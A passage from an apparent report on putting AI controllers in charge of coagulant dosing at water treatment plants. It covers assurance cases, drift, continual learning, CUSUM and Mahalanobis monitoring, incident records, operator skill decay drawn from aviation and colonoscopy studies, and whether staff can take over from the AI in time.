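The most useful step is to rest part of the safety claim on protection that is independent of the AI, instead of relying only on the AI's own record. After six clean months, the AI might still make up to six dangerous errors a year. If the independent protection misses no more than one error in 60, poorly treated water would reach the town at most about once in ten years. By the same rule of three, about 180 successful tests in a row would support that figure for the protection. A protective device is simple enough to test on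 demand, by blocking a sample pipe or feeding in a false signal, so 180 tests would take staff a few weeks. Supporting the same claim from the AI's record alone would take a few decades, because staff can't create events such as floods to test it. The argument holds only if the tests resemble real faults and the protection shares no sensor with the AI.

### When the case becomes paperwork

Critics say assurance cases can become thick documents that a supplier writes to justify a decision the customer has already made. A safety case of this kind contributed to the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who compiled the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of successful flying was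 safe anyway.

The same could easily happen at a waterworks. A small utility that buys an AI will probably receive its assurance case from the vendor, who knows the software best but also wants the sale. Templates make this easier, because a busy engineer can fill one in without learning anything about the plant. The Liaison Council still supplies one with its worked examples, which helps companies with no experience.

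The usual argument for a written safety case is that without one, the same assumptions still exist, but nobody can find them to challenge them. This seems right, but it only justifies a written case if somebody does challenge it. A utility can make that more likely by writing down, before the trial starts, which results would stop it from giving the AI control. For an AI that doses coagulant, these might be a single underdose that the protection missed, or three jar tests in a month that disagreed with the AI by more than 20%. The utility can also pay an engineer with no stake in the project to spend a week at the pilot plant trying to make the AI underdose, and include all the results in the case, including any attempts that succeeded.

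## Keeping the evidence valid while the plant and the AI change

An assurance case describes the plant and the AI as they were during the tests. Afterwards, probes can get dirty, pumps can wear, a forest can burn upstream, and the vendor can release a new version of the software. Such changes are drift if they make the test results a poorer guide to how the AI behaves now. The utility has to notice drift and decide how far the AI may change in response.

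### Four kinds of drift

| Where the drift is | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A film on a pH probe makes it read 0.3 too high | The AI responds to water that isn't there |
| Equipment | A worn pump delivers 27 mg/L of coagulant when the AI orders 30 | Each order has less effect than it had in the tests |
| Source water | Rain washes ash from a wildfire into the river | The dose that suited 20 NTU last year is too low at 20 NTU this year |
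| Software | An update changes how the program fills in a missing turbidity reading | The same plant data now lead to a different dose |

Wildfire is a concern at Drayton Valley. Alberta Municipalities' *Town of Drayton Valley uses AI for water treatment* lists the changing mix of organic and inorganic material in fire-prone parts of the watershed as a key challenge for the project.

The seemingly trivial change in the software example could be dangerous. Suppose the old version repeated the last turbidity reading when the signal dropped out, and the new one enters zero. If the signal drops out during a storm, the AI will dose as if the water were perfectly clear.

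Each kind of drift needs its own remedy. Retraining the AI makes sense when the river has changed, but not when a probe is dirty, because the retrained AI will be wrong once somebody cleans the probe. Good maintenance can cause drift too. A new membrane lowers the pressure readings overnight, and an AI trained on data from the old membrane will have had no such readings to learn from.

### Frozen or still learning

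A frozen controller keeps the rule that passed its tests, so the utility knows exactly what it is running, but the rule becomes less suitable as the plant changes. A controller that keeps learning can adapt to changes in the river, but if it was tested in January, by June it may be using a rule that those tests didn't cover.

If the controller changes every week, no version ever has more than 168 hours of operation behind it. By the rule of three, a week without failures excludes only failure rates above one in 56 hours. Supporters of continued learning could argue that the utility should test the learning method as a whole, since its record keeps growing through every update. That record is useful, but what the method learns depends on the data it receives, so four good summers are weak evidence about what it will learn from a blocked turbidity meter.

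Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that the real world is too complex for any training period to cover, so an agent that still receives a trustworthy reward signal will perform worse than it could if it stops learning. With periodic retraining, performance declines until somebody notices and retrains the agent, then declines again. Their examples include Cursor, whose code-completion software updates about every two hours, and the ride-hailing company Lyft, which earned over $30 million a year in extra revenue from a matching system that keeps learning while in use.

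These are good results, but a bad code suggestion wastes only a second or two of a programmer's time. The examples are evidence about average performance, where continued learning is strongest. Behdin and colleagues also argue that frozen controllers aren't safer, because they either degrade or need people to step in. Freezing a controller indeed doesn't keep it safe, but a controller that keeps learning can also fail by learning something false.

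Suppose the settled-water turbidity meter sticks at 0.8 NTU over a weekend. The AI trims the coagulant dose from 30 to 26 mg/L, the reading stays at 0.8, and the AI wrongly learns that 26 works just as well. On Monday a technician repairs the meter. A frozen controller would return to normal at once, but one that learns would keep the error until enough good data had corrected it. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt learning, and limit their argument to cases where the reward signal can be trusted. Drinking water only partly meets that condition, because turbidity readings arrive promptly but don't fully reflect *Cryptosporidium* removal.

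Control software that keeps learning during operation is already on sale. RLCore launched one such product, RLTune, in June 2026 and says it adjusts to seasons and equipment wear without manual retuning. Operating limits restrict its doses, but they don't show whether a newly learned rule works well.

### The Drayton Valley prediction study

The most direct evidence from water treatment comes from *GVFs in the real world* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used data from the Drayton Valley pilot plant, which produces about 31 million sets of readings a year. They removed the sensor channels that never changed, leaving 185 of 480. Their neural network received the readings from those channels, an average of each channel's past readings weighted toward the most recent, and information about the plant's operating mode.

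The study tested prediction, not control. The agent had to predict a discounted sum of a sensor's future readings, which is like the return in reinforcement learning but with readings in place of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reading every second, the sum mainly reflects the next 100 seconds. If membrane pressure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.6, the correct prediction would be 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 60. The agent also learns by the same step-by-step rule as a reinforcement learning controller.

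In one experiment, the agent trained on four days of data from November 2022 and made predictions for the fifth. An agent that had stopped learning did well, which isn't surprising, because the river barely changes in a day and dirt takes weeks to affect the sensors.

The more important experiment had a longer gap between training and testing. The agents trained on data from 1 to 23 November, the researchers used the following week's data to choose settings, and the test ran from 1 to 7 December. Readings were now ten seconds apart, so predictions covered about 17 minutes. One agent was frozen and the other kept learning. Both agents' predictions of incoming water temperature and membrane pressure started far from the correct values. The learning agent's predictions soon moved close to those values and stayed close for the rest of the week, but the frozen agent's did not.

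Janjua and colleagues show this result only in graphs, without error figures for the two agents, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The comparison may also understate how accurate a frozen agent can be. For this experiment, the researchers chose the starting network by its error on the training data, after 25,000 passes through the data for temperature and 50,000 for pressure. This can favour a network that has memorised the November data. A network chosen for its accuracy in the last week of November might have predicted early December much more accurately. The experiment shows that continued learning can correct a poor starting network, but it doesn't show that every frozen agent would be out of date within a week.

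The researchers replayed recorded data in time order. For prediction, this is as good as a live test, because a prediction doesn't alter the water. It isn't as good for control, because a controller as far off as these agents were at the start of December would have been dosing the town's water while it caught up.

Coblin and colleagues later tested longer gaps at the same pilot, again for prediction only. They trained an agent on six months of data, then tried different learning rates on data from one week, one month and three months after the training period. After one week, the agent predicted membrane pressure well even if it learned very slowly, but with longer gaps the slowest learners did worse. They also tried to find the best learning rate in advance using their substitute for a simulator, but the substitute couldn't reproduce the conditions of a particular month. So an agent probably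 needs to learn faster as its training data age, but nobody yet has a reliable way to work out how much faster.

### Ways to update a controller

One way to keep the evidence valid is to limit what learning can change. Janjua and colleagues suggest a design for future controllers in which the control rules stay fixed and only the prediction model keeps learning. A rule might be to wash the filter when predicted membrane pressure passes a set value. Operators can read and test the rule, although a bad prediction can still trigger it at the wrong time. For chemical doses, the utility could let the AI learn only a small correction to a tested dose, and jar-test the highest and lowest doses that the correction allows. The dose would still be wrong whenever the river changed by more than the correction could cover.

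Another option is to let a copy of the AI learn in the background while a tested version runs the plant. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes something close to this for 14 gates between the sea and a fjord on Denmark's west coast. The software learns in a digital twin, and with each new forecast it starts training a new strategy to replace the current one.

A waterworks would need to test each new version of the AI before it replaces the old one, using the same past floods, blocked sample pipes and jar tests that the original version passed. Drayton Valley has had places where a copy of the AI could learn. According to Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021) and its 2023 update, the pilot sent all its treated water to the sewer, and Amii built a simulator of the main plant from its data. But testing takes staff time and delays updates. If each round lasts two weeks, the version in charge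 will always have learned from data at least two weeks old, which is too old for the spring melt.

Retraining on a schedule is easier to plan, but the river's water quality doesn't change on that schedule. An AI that retrains on 1 April, using the winter's data, will be adapted to clear water just as the snow starts to melt. It may also lose what it learned the previous spring, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping data from old floods in the training set and repeating the flood tests after every retraining. A utility might instead bring back last spring's tested version, but that version would need at least a short check because the sensors and membranes may have changed since then.

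The utility can require new approval after defined changes, such as a new coagulant, membrane, sensor model, software version or reward. The amount of testing should match the change. A replacement turbidity meter might need a few days in shadow mode, while a new reward should require repeating the whole series of tests. Requiring approval slows useful fixes and tempts people to describe big changes as minor. It also misses gradual drift, such as a pump losing 1% of its output each month, because no single event triggers a review.

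Staff should test the AI, its alarms and its fallback together, even if only one of them has changed. For robots, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends checking detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible together. In a water plant, an alarm fast enough for an AI that changes the dose by 1 mg/L an hour may be too slow for a version that changes it by 5 mg/L an hour.

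Vendor updates are the easiest change to miss because the utility doesn't make them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, advises operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose which AI features a product contains. Vendors should also disclose any sign that the AI can act wrongly, and operators should control when AI features are on. The utility should refuse automatic updates and keep the previous version ready to restore.

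For an AI that sets coagulant doses, it seems best to train new versions in the background and test each one before it replaces the version in use. Between replacements, a small, bounded correction can adjust for changes in the river, as long as learning stops whenever a sensor is in doubt. Retraining on a schedule alone is the weakest choice, because it replaces a tested version without ensuring that the new one suits the water.

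### Checking the sensors and the inputs

The oldest check on an online meter is for an operator to take water from the same point and measure it on a separate laboratory instrument. One difference of 0.2 NTU may be chance, but the same difference ten days running suggests that the meter has drifted. Daily samples are frequent enough to catch a film that builds up over weeks, but far too infrequent to catch a pipe that clogs in a storm.

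Staff also need to know when the AI is working outside the conditions of its tests. The simplest check compares each reading with the range in the training data, but a combination of readings can be strange when every reading is normal. Suppose raw-water turbidity and coagulant dose usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. For two measurements it is

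T² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. If both are 1.5 above average, T² is about 2.4, which is ordinary. If turbidity is 1.5 above and the dose 1.5 below, T² is 45, far beyond the usual 95% threshold of 6.

In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) used this distance to monitor a learned controller in a detailed simulation of a district heating network. They calculated eight measures of efficiency, cost, demand and broken constraints over 12-hour windows, and compared them with 35 days of acceptable operation. They let the controller adapt only after the distance had stayed above its threshold for three days, because constant learning can cause forgetting and needless changes.

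They tested three kinds of drift. In the first, the water supplied to the network was one degree colder than the controller's setpoint. In the second, heat demand moved slightly outside the range of the training data. Small, bounded adjustments to the controller restored acceptable performance in both cases by about the eighth day. In the third, demand moved much further outside that range, the adjustments failed, and the program had to refit its model of the network.

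Mallick and colleagues set the threshold at a 95% level, although they note that their data don't quite meet the assumptions behind that figure. If the data did, about one normal window in 20 would exceed the threshold, or one every ten days. Waiting three days screens out most of these false alarms. That wait is reasonable when drift mainly wastes heat, but three days of underdosed coagulant could make a town's residents ill.

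This kind of monitoring also can't catch a clogged turbidity meter during a storm, because the false reading and the low dose it causes look normal together.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A slow rise in settled-water turbidity can stay below an ordinary alarm for days. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects it by adding up small deviations. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts as its main use. For a rise, the formula is

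Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − K)

where xᵢ is the latest reading, μ is the normal average and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart gives an alarm when C exceeds a limit H. Engineers usually set K to half the rise they want to detect.

Suppose settled water normally averages 1.0 NTU with a standard deviation of 0.2, and staff want to detect a rise of 0.2. K is then 0.1, and each hour the chart adds the reading minus 1.1. Staff set H at five standard deviations, or 1.0 NTU.

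| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (NTU) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The alarm goes off in hour 9, although no reading went above 1.4 NTU. A simple alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at 1.6 NTU, would not have gone off. A sudden fault would trigger the alarm much faster. If turbidity jumped to 2.0 NTU, C would pass the limit at the second reading.

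After an update, staff can make the chart more sensitive by giving it a head start. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* says a head start has little effect on false alarms when the process is normal. If C started at 0.5 in the example, the alarm would come in hour 6.

Equipment drift can go unseen on a turbidity chart because the AI compensates for it. As a coagulant pump wears, the AI keeps raising the dose it requests to keep the water clear, so turbidity hardly changes until the pump reaches its maximum. Staff should therefore also chart the difference between the dose the AI requests and the jar-test dose.

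### When to leave AI control

The limit H determines how often the chart gives a false alarm. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* (2026), a chart that detects both rises and falls, with H set at five standard deviations, gives a false alarm every 465 samples on average. A chart that detects only rises gives half as many false alarms.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Average time to detect a 0.2 NTU rise | False alarms a year |
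|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 8 hours | About 26 |
| 5 | About 10 hours | About 9 |

These figures assume that hourly readings are independent. Turbidity readings aren't, because water that is cloudy at noon is usually still cloudy at one o'clock, so false alarms will be more frequent. Staff can get a better estimate of the false alarm rate by running the chart on last year's data.

SAS, which makes statistical software, lists economic cost as one basis for choosing the limit. Suppose the plant has two real faults a year. With a limit of 4, only two of the year's 28 alarms are real, and operators will soon learn to expect no fault when an alarm sounds. With a limit of 5, two of 11 are real. Even then, ten such charts would give about 90 false alarms a year. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, cause needless downtime and can lead to further mistakes. Each false alarm that ends AI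 control also causes an unnecessary takeover.

The limit must also leave enough time to act. If underdosed water would get through the filters six hours after the mistake, and staff need two hours to arrive and run a jar test, the monitor has four hours to detect it. Two limits are a good compromise. At 4, the operator runs a jar test while the AI stays in control. At 5, or if the jar test contradicts the AI, the plant switches to its fallback. A direct sign of danger, such as cloudy filtered water, should trigger the fallback without waiting for either limit.

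Repeated checking adds to the number of false alarms. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated independently every hour, would give at least one on about seven days in ten. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes a monitor that avoids this. It keeps a running score of the evidence against the claim that the system is moving safely, and the chance of a false alarm during a whole run stays below a chosen level however often the monitor checks. The controller changes only between runs. If each day were one run and the level were 5%, the plant could still have about 18 false alarms a year. The guarantee doesn't cover missed faults.

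Monitors can also become outdated. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares a frozen failure monitor for robots with one that keeps learning. In one selected example, the robot's fingers had worn in a way its camera couldn't see. The learning monitor gave an alarm after 3.5 seconds, while the frozen monitor's score peaked at 0.71, just below its threshold of 0.73. A chart with its average set at 1.0 NTU has the same weakness if the water normally settles to 1.4 in spring. But staff who reset the average whenever the chart gives an alarm may treat a failing process as normal, so they should run a jar test before each reset.

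### Records for an investigation

Suppose settled water turned cloudy at 3 a.m. while the coagulant dose was at its lower limit of 20 mg/L. An investigator would need these records:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings, both raw and as the AI received them | Whether the AI had false data or misused good data |
| The dose the AI requested and the dose the pump delivered | Whether the AI asked for 20 mg/L, or asked for 12 and the PLC raised it |
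| Software version and a copy of the learned model | Which rule produced the request |
| Operating limits, reward and alarm settings in force | Whether somebody had recently widened a limit |
| Operator actions, maintenance and chemical deliveries | Whether somebody overrode the AI, cleaned a probe or connected a weaker batch |

If the AI learns continuously, a version number isn't enough to identify the model, because the model at 3 a.m. differs from the one at midnight. The plant has to save copies of the model, which need little storage. The network in the Drayton Valley study has about 723,000 weights, which take up roughly 3 megabytes, so hourly copies would need about 25 gigabytes a year. A year of readings from all 480 channels would need about 60 gigabytes.

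Incomplete logs are most likely to be inadequate when investigators need to reconstruct a failure. The robot logs in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* contained processed features but no camera images, so the researchers had to recreate two episodes from the recorded starting conditions. The replay of the successful episode matched the log closely throughout, but the replay of the failed episode diverged after four steps.

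A utility can find such gaps before an accident. Once a month, an engineer can pick an hour at random and try to reproduce the AI's doses from the log alone. If the doses don't match, something that affected them is missing from the log.

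## What happens to operator skill when routine tuning stops

When a monitor ends AI control, the operator who takes over may not have chosen a coagulant dose for months. Skill decay is the loss of a once-mastered ability through lack of use, and engineers worried about it in process plants long before learned controllers existed. Its severity depends on the skill, because routine tuning exercises some skills every day and others hardly at all.

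### Five kinds of skill

Suppose again that silt has clogged the raw-water turbidity meter during a storm, and the AI is dosing 25 mg/L of coagulant when the water needs 50. The operator needs five skills to put this right.

| Skill | What the operator has to do in the storm | Does routine tuning exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual execution | Run a jar test, convert the dose to a feed rate and set the pump | Yes |
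| Knowledge of this plant | Remember that this river usually needs about 50 mg/L when it turns brown | Yes, if operators see the results of their doses |
| Awareness of its present state | Know that two filters were nearly due for washing when the rain began | Yes, because choosing a dose means looking at the plant |
| Fault diagnosis | Work out that the meter is wrong and the river really is muddy | Only when the water responds unexpectedly |
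| Judging when to trust the AI | Stop AI control although no alarm has sounded | No |

Judging an AI is a skill that operators don't practice when they tune by hand, so it can't fade when tuning stops. They have to learn it from scratch by seeing the AI make mistakes, and a good AI makes few. The skill seems hard to learn. *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* (Karl, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. One likely reason is that people accept some of the AI's bad answers and overrule some of its good ones.

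The skills also fade at different speeds. An operator back from a two-week holiday knows the plant about as well as before, but doesn't know how it ran last night.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument about automation and skill in process plants comes from a psychologist at University College London, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

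1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. Routine work keeps operators skilled.
3. Operators are left with the cases that designers couldn't automate, which are rare and hard.
4. Therefore operators have the least practice when the plant needs them most.

The first premise holds for a controller that sets doses by itself, but such a controller removes less work than it sounds. With at most one dose change a day, each of five operators on a rota made no more than about 70 of these decisions a year. They may still have been most of the practice an operator got.

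Bainbridge points to studies of people moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators do it smoothly with few actions, while beginners make the process swing around the target. The sense of how much to change and when deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy corrections. In coagulation, a dose takes hours to show its full effect, so that confusion could last a whole shift.

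Bainbridge also argues that people gain working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. Routine tuning only partly provides this. An operator who raises the dose at the end of a shift may never see what happened, and one who spends 100 calm winter days at 25 mg/L learns little about storms. Jar tests give much quicker feedback and need the weekly practice that Schott recommends, so the premise is convincing for them and for awareness of the plant's present state. It is weaker for storms and faults because routine tuning doesn't cover them well.

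The third premise looks right for a good controller. Suppose a plant with five operators has ten muddy-water events a year, so that each operator deals with two. If the AI handles nine of them, one a year is left, and each operator deals with one every five years. That event will probably involve a failed sensor or water unlike any the AI has handled before. A less reliable AI would give operators more practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

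Operators will get less practice, but that does not necessarily make the town less safe. Suppose operators used to mishandle one event in 50, or one every five years at ten events a year. If the AI handles nine of those ten events well and operators take the tenth, their error rate could rise tenfold, to one in five, and the plant would do no worse than before. The real margin is smaller because the tenth event is likely to be the hardest, and smaller still if operators also have to notice the AI's silent errors in the other nine.

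### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots handed much of their routine work to computers decades before water operators did. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they flew with all the aids off at least sometimes.

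The pilots had kept their manual flying skills fairly well. During arrival, when they flew without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error.

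| Navigation task | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Almost everyone could still work the radio equipment. The errors came from failing to check where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

The researchers also disabled the usual warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't checked the others. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning, and eight triggered it four times or more. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings in training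 did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

A clogged turbidity meter is much like a lagging altimeter. Running a jar test resembles tuning the radio, a skill people retain, while deciding which of two readings to believe resembles the tasks the pilots did badly. If the pattern carries over, an operator might still run a jar test perfectly but not think to run one.

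Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that automation caused the errors. The same pilots might have made them 20 years earlier. The test was also harder than real flying in one respect, because the copilot was told not to point out problems. An older experiment that they describe gives better evidence of skill loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Well-learned hand-eye skills lasted, but memory for procedures and other mental skills declined significantly. Water operators don't stop work altogether, so they should lose less than that in four months. But few of them have ever practised dosing as intensively as pilots practise flying.

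Pilots abandoning a landing also did worse with some automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand with the automatic throttle on, but only two of 32 when they controlled everything themselves. The fallback at many water plants is also partly automated, with the operator choosing the dose while older automation runs the filters. Operators at these plants may need a different skill from running everything by hand.

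### People kept out of the control loop

Operators can lose awareness of the plant's present state without losing any skill. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI, and then made the system fail. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had while the system was working made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness was most likely lost because people went from working things out to passively receiving information.

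The problem can therefore start on the first day of AI control, even with a fully skilled operator. Bainbridge noticed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an AI in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

A laboratory navigation task is weak evidence of how much this matters in a slow process. A few extra seconds are harmless when coagulant takes hours to act. But the slowness makes recent history more important, because the water now in the settling basin received its dose hours ago. An operator who set that dose will probably remember it and the reason for it, while one who left it to the AI will have to reconstruct both from trend charts.

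One remedy is to give the operator part of the job. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tried this in a simulated control task and reported better performance and safety, in normal operation and when the automation failed. For a water plant, this result favours an AI that needs approval over one that sets doses alone, as long as operators think about each recommendation before accepting it.

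### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence on skill and modern AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared results at four Polish centres from the three months before they introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, they used it on some days and not on others.

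| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

There is good reason to doubt that lost skill explains all of the decline in detection. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would also happen if those centres had earlier had a few lucky months.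 Detection with the AI on was also lower than before the AI arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something else changed too, such as the mix of patients. The researchers list most of these problems, and in a later reply to critics they called the work "hypothesis-generating".

Other studies haven't found the same decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) discusses a three-year study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, with more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. It reports that unaided detection didn't deteriorate after the AI arrived, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer, mentions a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost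 skill.

If the Polish decline was real, three months seems too short for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, so a change of habit is a more plausible cause. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. A water operator could develop a similar habit and stop walking out to check the settling basin, expecting the AI to raise an alarm. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on many days, whereas an operator whose AI sets every dose may go months without doing so.

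### Evidence from water plants

The closest thing to a test in water treatment comes from ten plants in South Australia that the company TRILITY runs. *Hybrid machine learning process improves operations in South Australian trial* (Braun, Ireland and Klaric, 2020) describes two tools that the company gave its staff. One suggests a dose of alum, with a high and a low estimate, but operators still set the dose. The other tracks the condition of the filters.

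In the year after the dosing tool was introduced, operators changed the alum dose 56% more often on average than in the year before, and the number of changes rose at all ten plants. So an AI that only gives advice can lead operators to do more routine tuning. The tool may not be the only cause of the increase, since managers could now compare plants on a dashboard and the company encouraged operators to compete.

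The operators' doses also moved closer to the tool's suggestions. Braun and colleagues, who worked for TRILITY, treat this as a sign of trust, which it may be. Operators might have learned from the tool how the dose should change with the river water, in which case they would now choose better doses without it, or they might have been copying its suggestions. The trial measured only behaviour, so it could not separate the two explanations. Hiding the suggestions for a few days and checking the operators' choices against jar tests would have done so.

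Ayres, Bullen and May (2026), in *Smart Water Reliability*, give a gloomier account of how digital monitoring affects water staff. Experienced operators used to notice that a pump "sounded wrong" before any instrument detected a problem. They say some employers now tell staff who notice an odd smell or vibration to wait until a sensor confirms it, to save on site visits. Newer operators pick up older operators' distrust of the sensors without the experience that justified it. The dashboards that show slow trends are often in a head office, where nobody knows the plant well enough to interpret them.

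This preprint is based on its authors' 60 combined years of commissioning work, not on measurements, and is mostly about monitoring rather than AI control. Its most useful point is that management, as well as software, can cause operators to lose skill. Operators who are not allowed to act on an unusual noise will soon stop listening for one, whether a person or software sets the coagulant dose.

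No published study seems to have measured the skill of operators at an AI-run water plant over time. The closest evidence is the report that K-water's operators have trouble following the AI's reasoning.

Such a study would be cheap. Every three months, each operator could pick a dose for a sample of muddied river water without seeing the AI's choice, and a jar test would show how far off the operator's dose was. If the tests began a year before the AI took control, they would provide the baseline that Casner and colleagues lacked. Plants due to get the AI later could serve as the comparison group missing from the Polish study.

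### The case that skill shifts instead of fading

Many people in the industry think the worry about operators losing skill is overdone, and they have a reasonable case. An AI that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. An operator used to make at most one, so at least 287 are new work that no operator ever practised.

The comparison with pilots suggests that learned controllers could erode operators' skill more than earlier automation did. Most towns still get safe water after earlier automation, but that automation mostly replaced manual work, which the pilots could still do well. A learned controller replaces the work of deciding what the plant needs, which is closer to what the pilots did badly.

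A third argument is that operators will spend the time they save on more useful work. An operator who no longer has to set the daily dose could inspect the filters properly or trace a fault that has been building for weeks. Dhanasekar, Meeker and Karmous-Edwards (2026), in *The Augmented Operator*, describe the job as shifting from "doing" to "reviewing". In a journal letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of shift skill reallocation. They argue that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

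Operators freed from routine tuning could spend the time on diagnosis, but they won't necessarily do so. Cockpit automation was also supposed to free pilots to follow the flight. When Casner and colleagues asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew with neither the autopilot nor the steering display. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, and that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual on the night shift unless managers were there. A utility that wants operators to spend the freed time on diagnosis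 would have to assign that work, for example by asking them to explain every large gap between the AI's dose and the dose indicated by the jar test.

The strongest argument for AI concerns knowledge that utilities will soon lose anyway as operators retire. Karl cites an EPA estimate that about a third of US water operators will be eligible to retire within a decade. In 2003, when he was new to the job, a faulty level sensor let a storage tank overflow at night. Neither he nor his manager, who was also new, knew what level was safe, because the people who had chosen it were gone. Engineers took more than six weeks to work out why that one setpoint had been chosen.

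Karl now runs a company that sells software for recording such reasons, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but it is a real one, and language models seem well suited to it. Dhanasekar and colleagues describe a chlorine adviser for small systems, based partly on a long interview with a veteran engineer called Jerry. A controller trained on a veteran's doses preserves much less, because it reproduces the doses without the reasons. Even a good written explanation may not be enough. Karl also describes a wastewater plant where a gate failed and the operator on shift couldn't close it, although the plant had a written procedure.

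The effect on new operators is the hardest for either side to establish. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have those skills. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards. The study had only six endoscopists, and their AI was better suited to teaching than a dosing controller is likely to be. It marks a growth on the screen, so the trainee sees at once what one looks like. A dosing controller shows a dose, such as 50 mg/L, and a new operator who has never seen 25 mg/L fail has little way of knowing why the higher dose is needed.

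## Whether staff can take over in time

An operator who has kept all their skills may still be unable to take over from a learned controller if the alarm comes too late or the older controls no longer work. Suppliers often respond that staff can override the AI at any time, but this claim can mean three different things.

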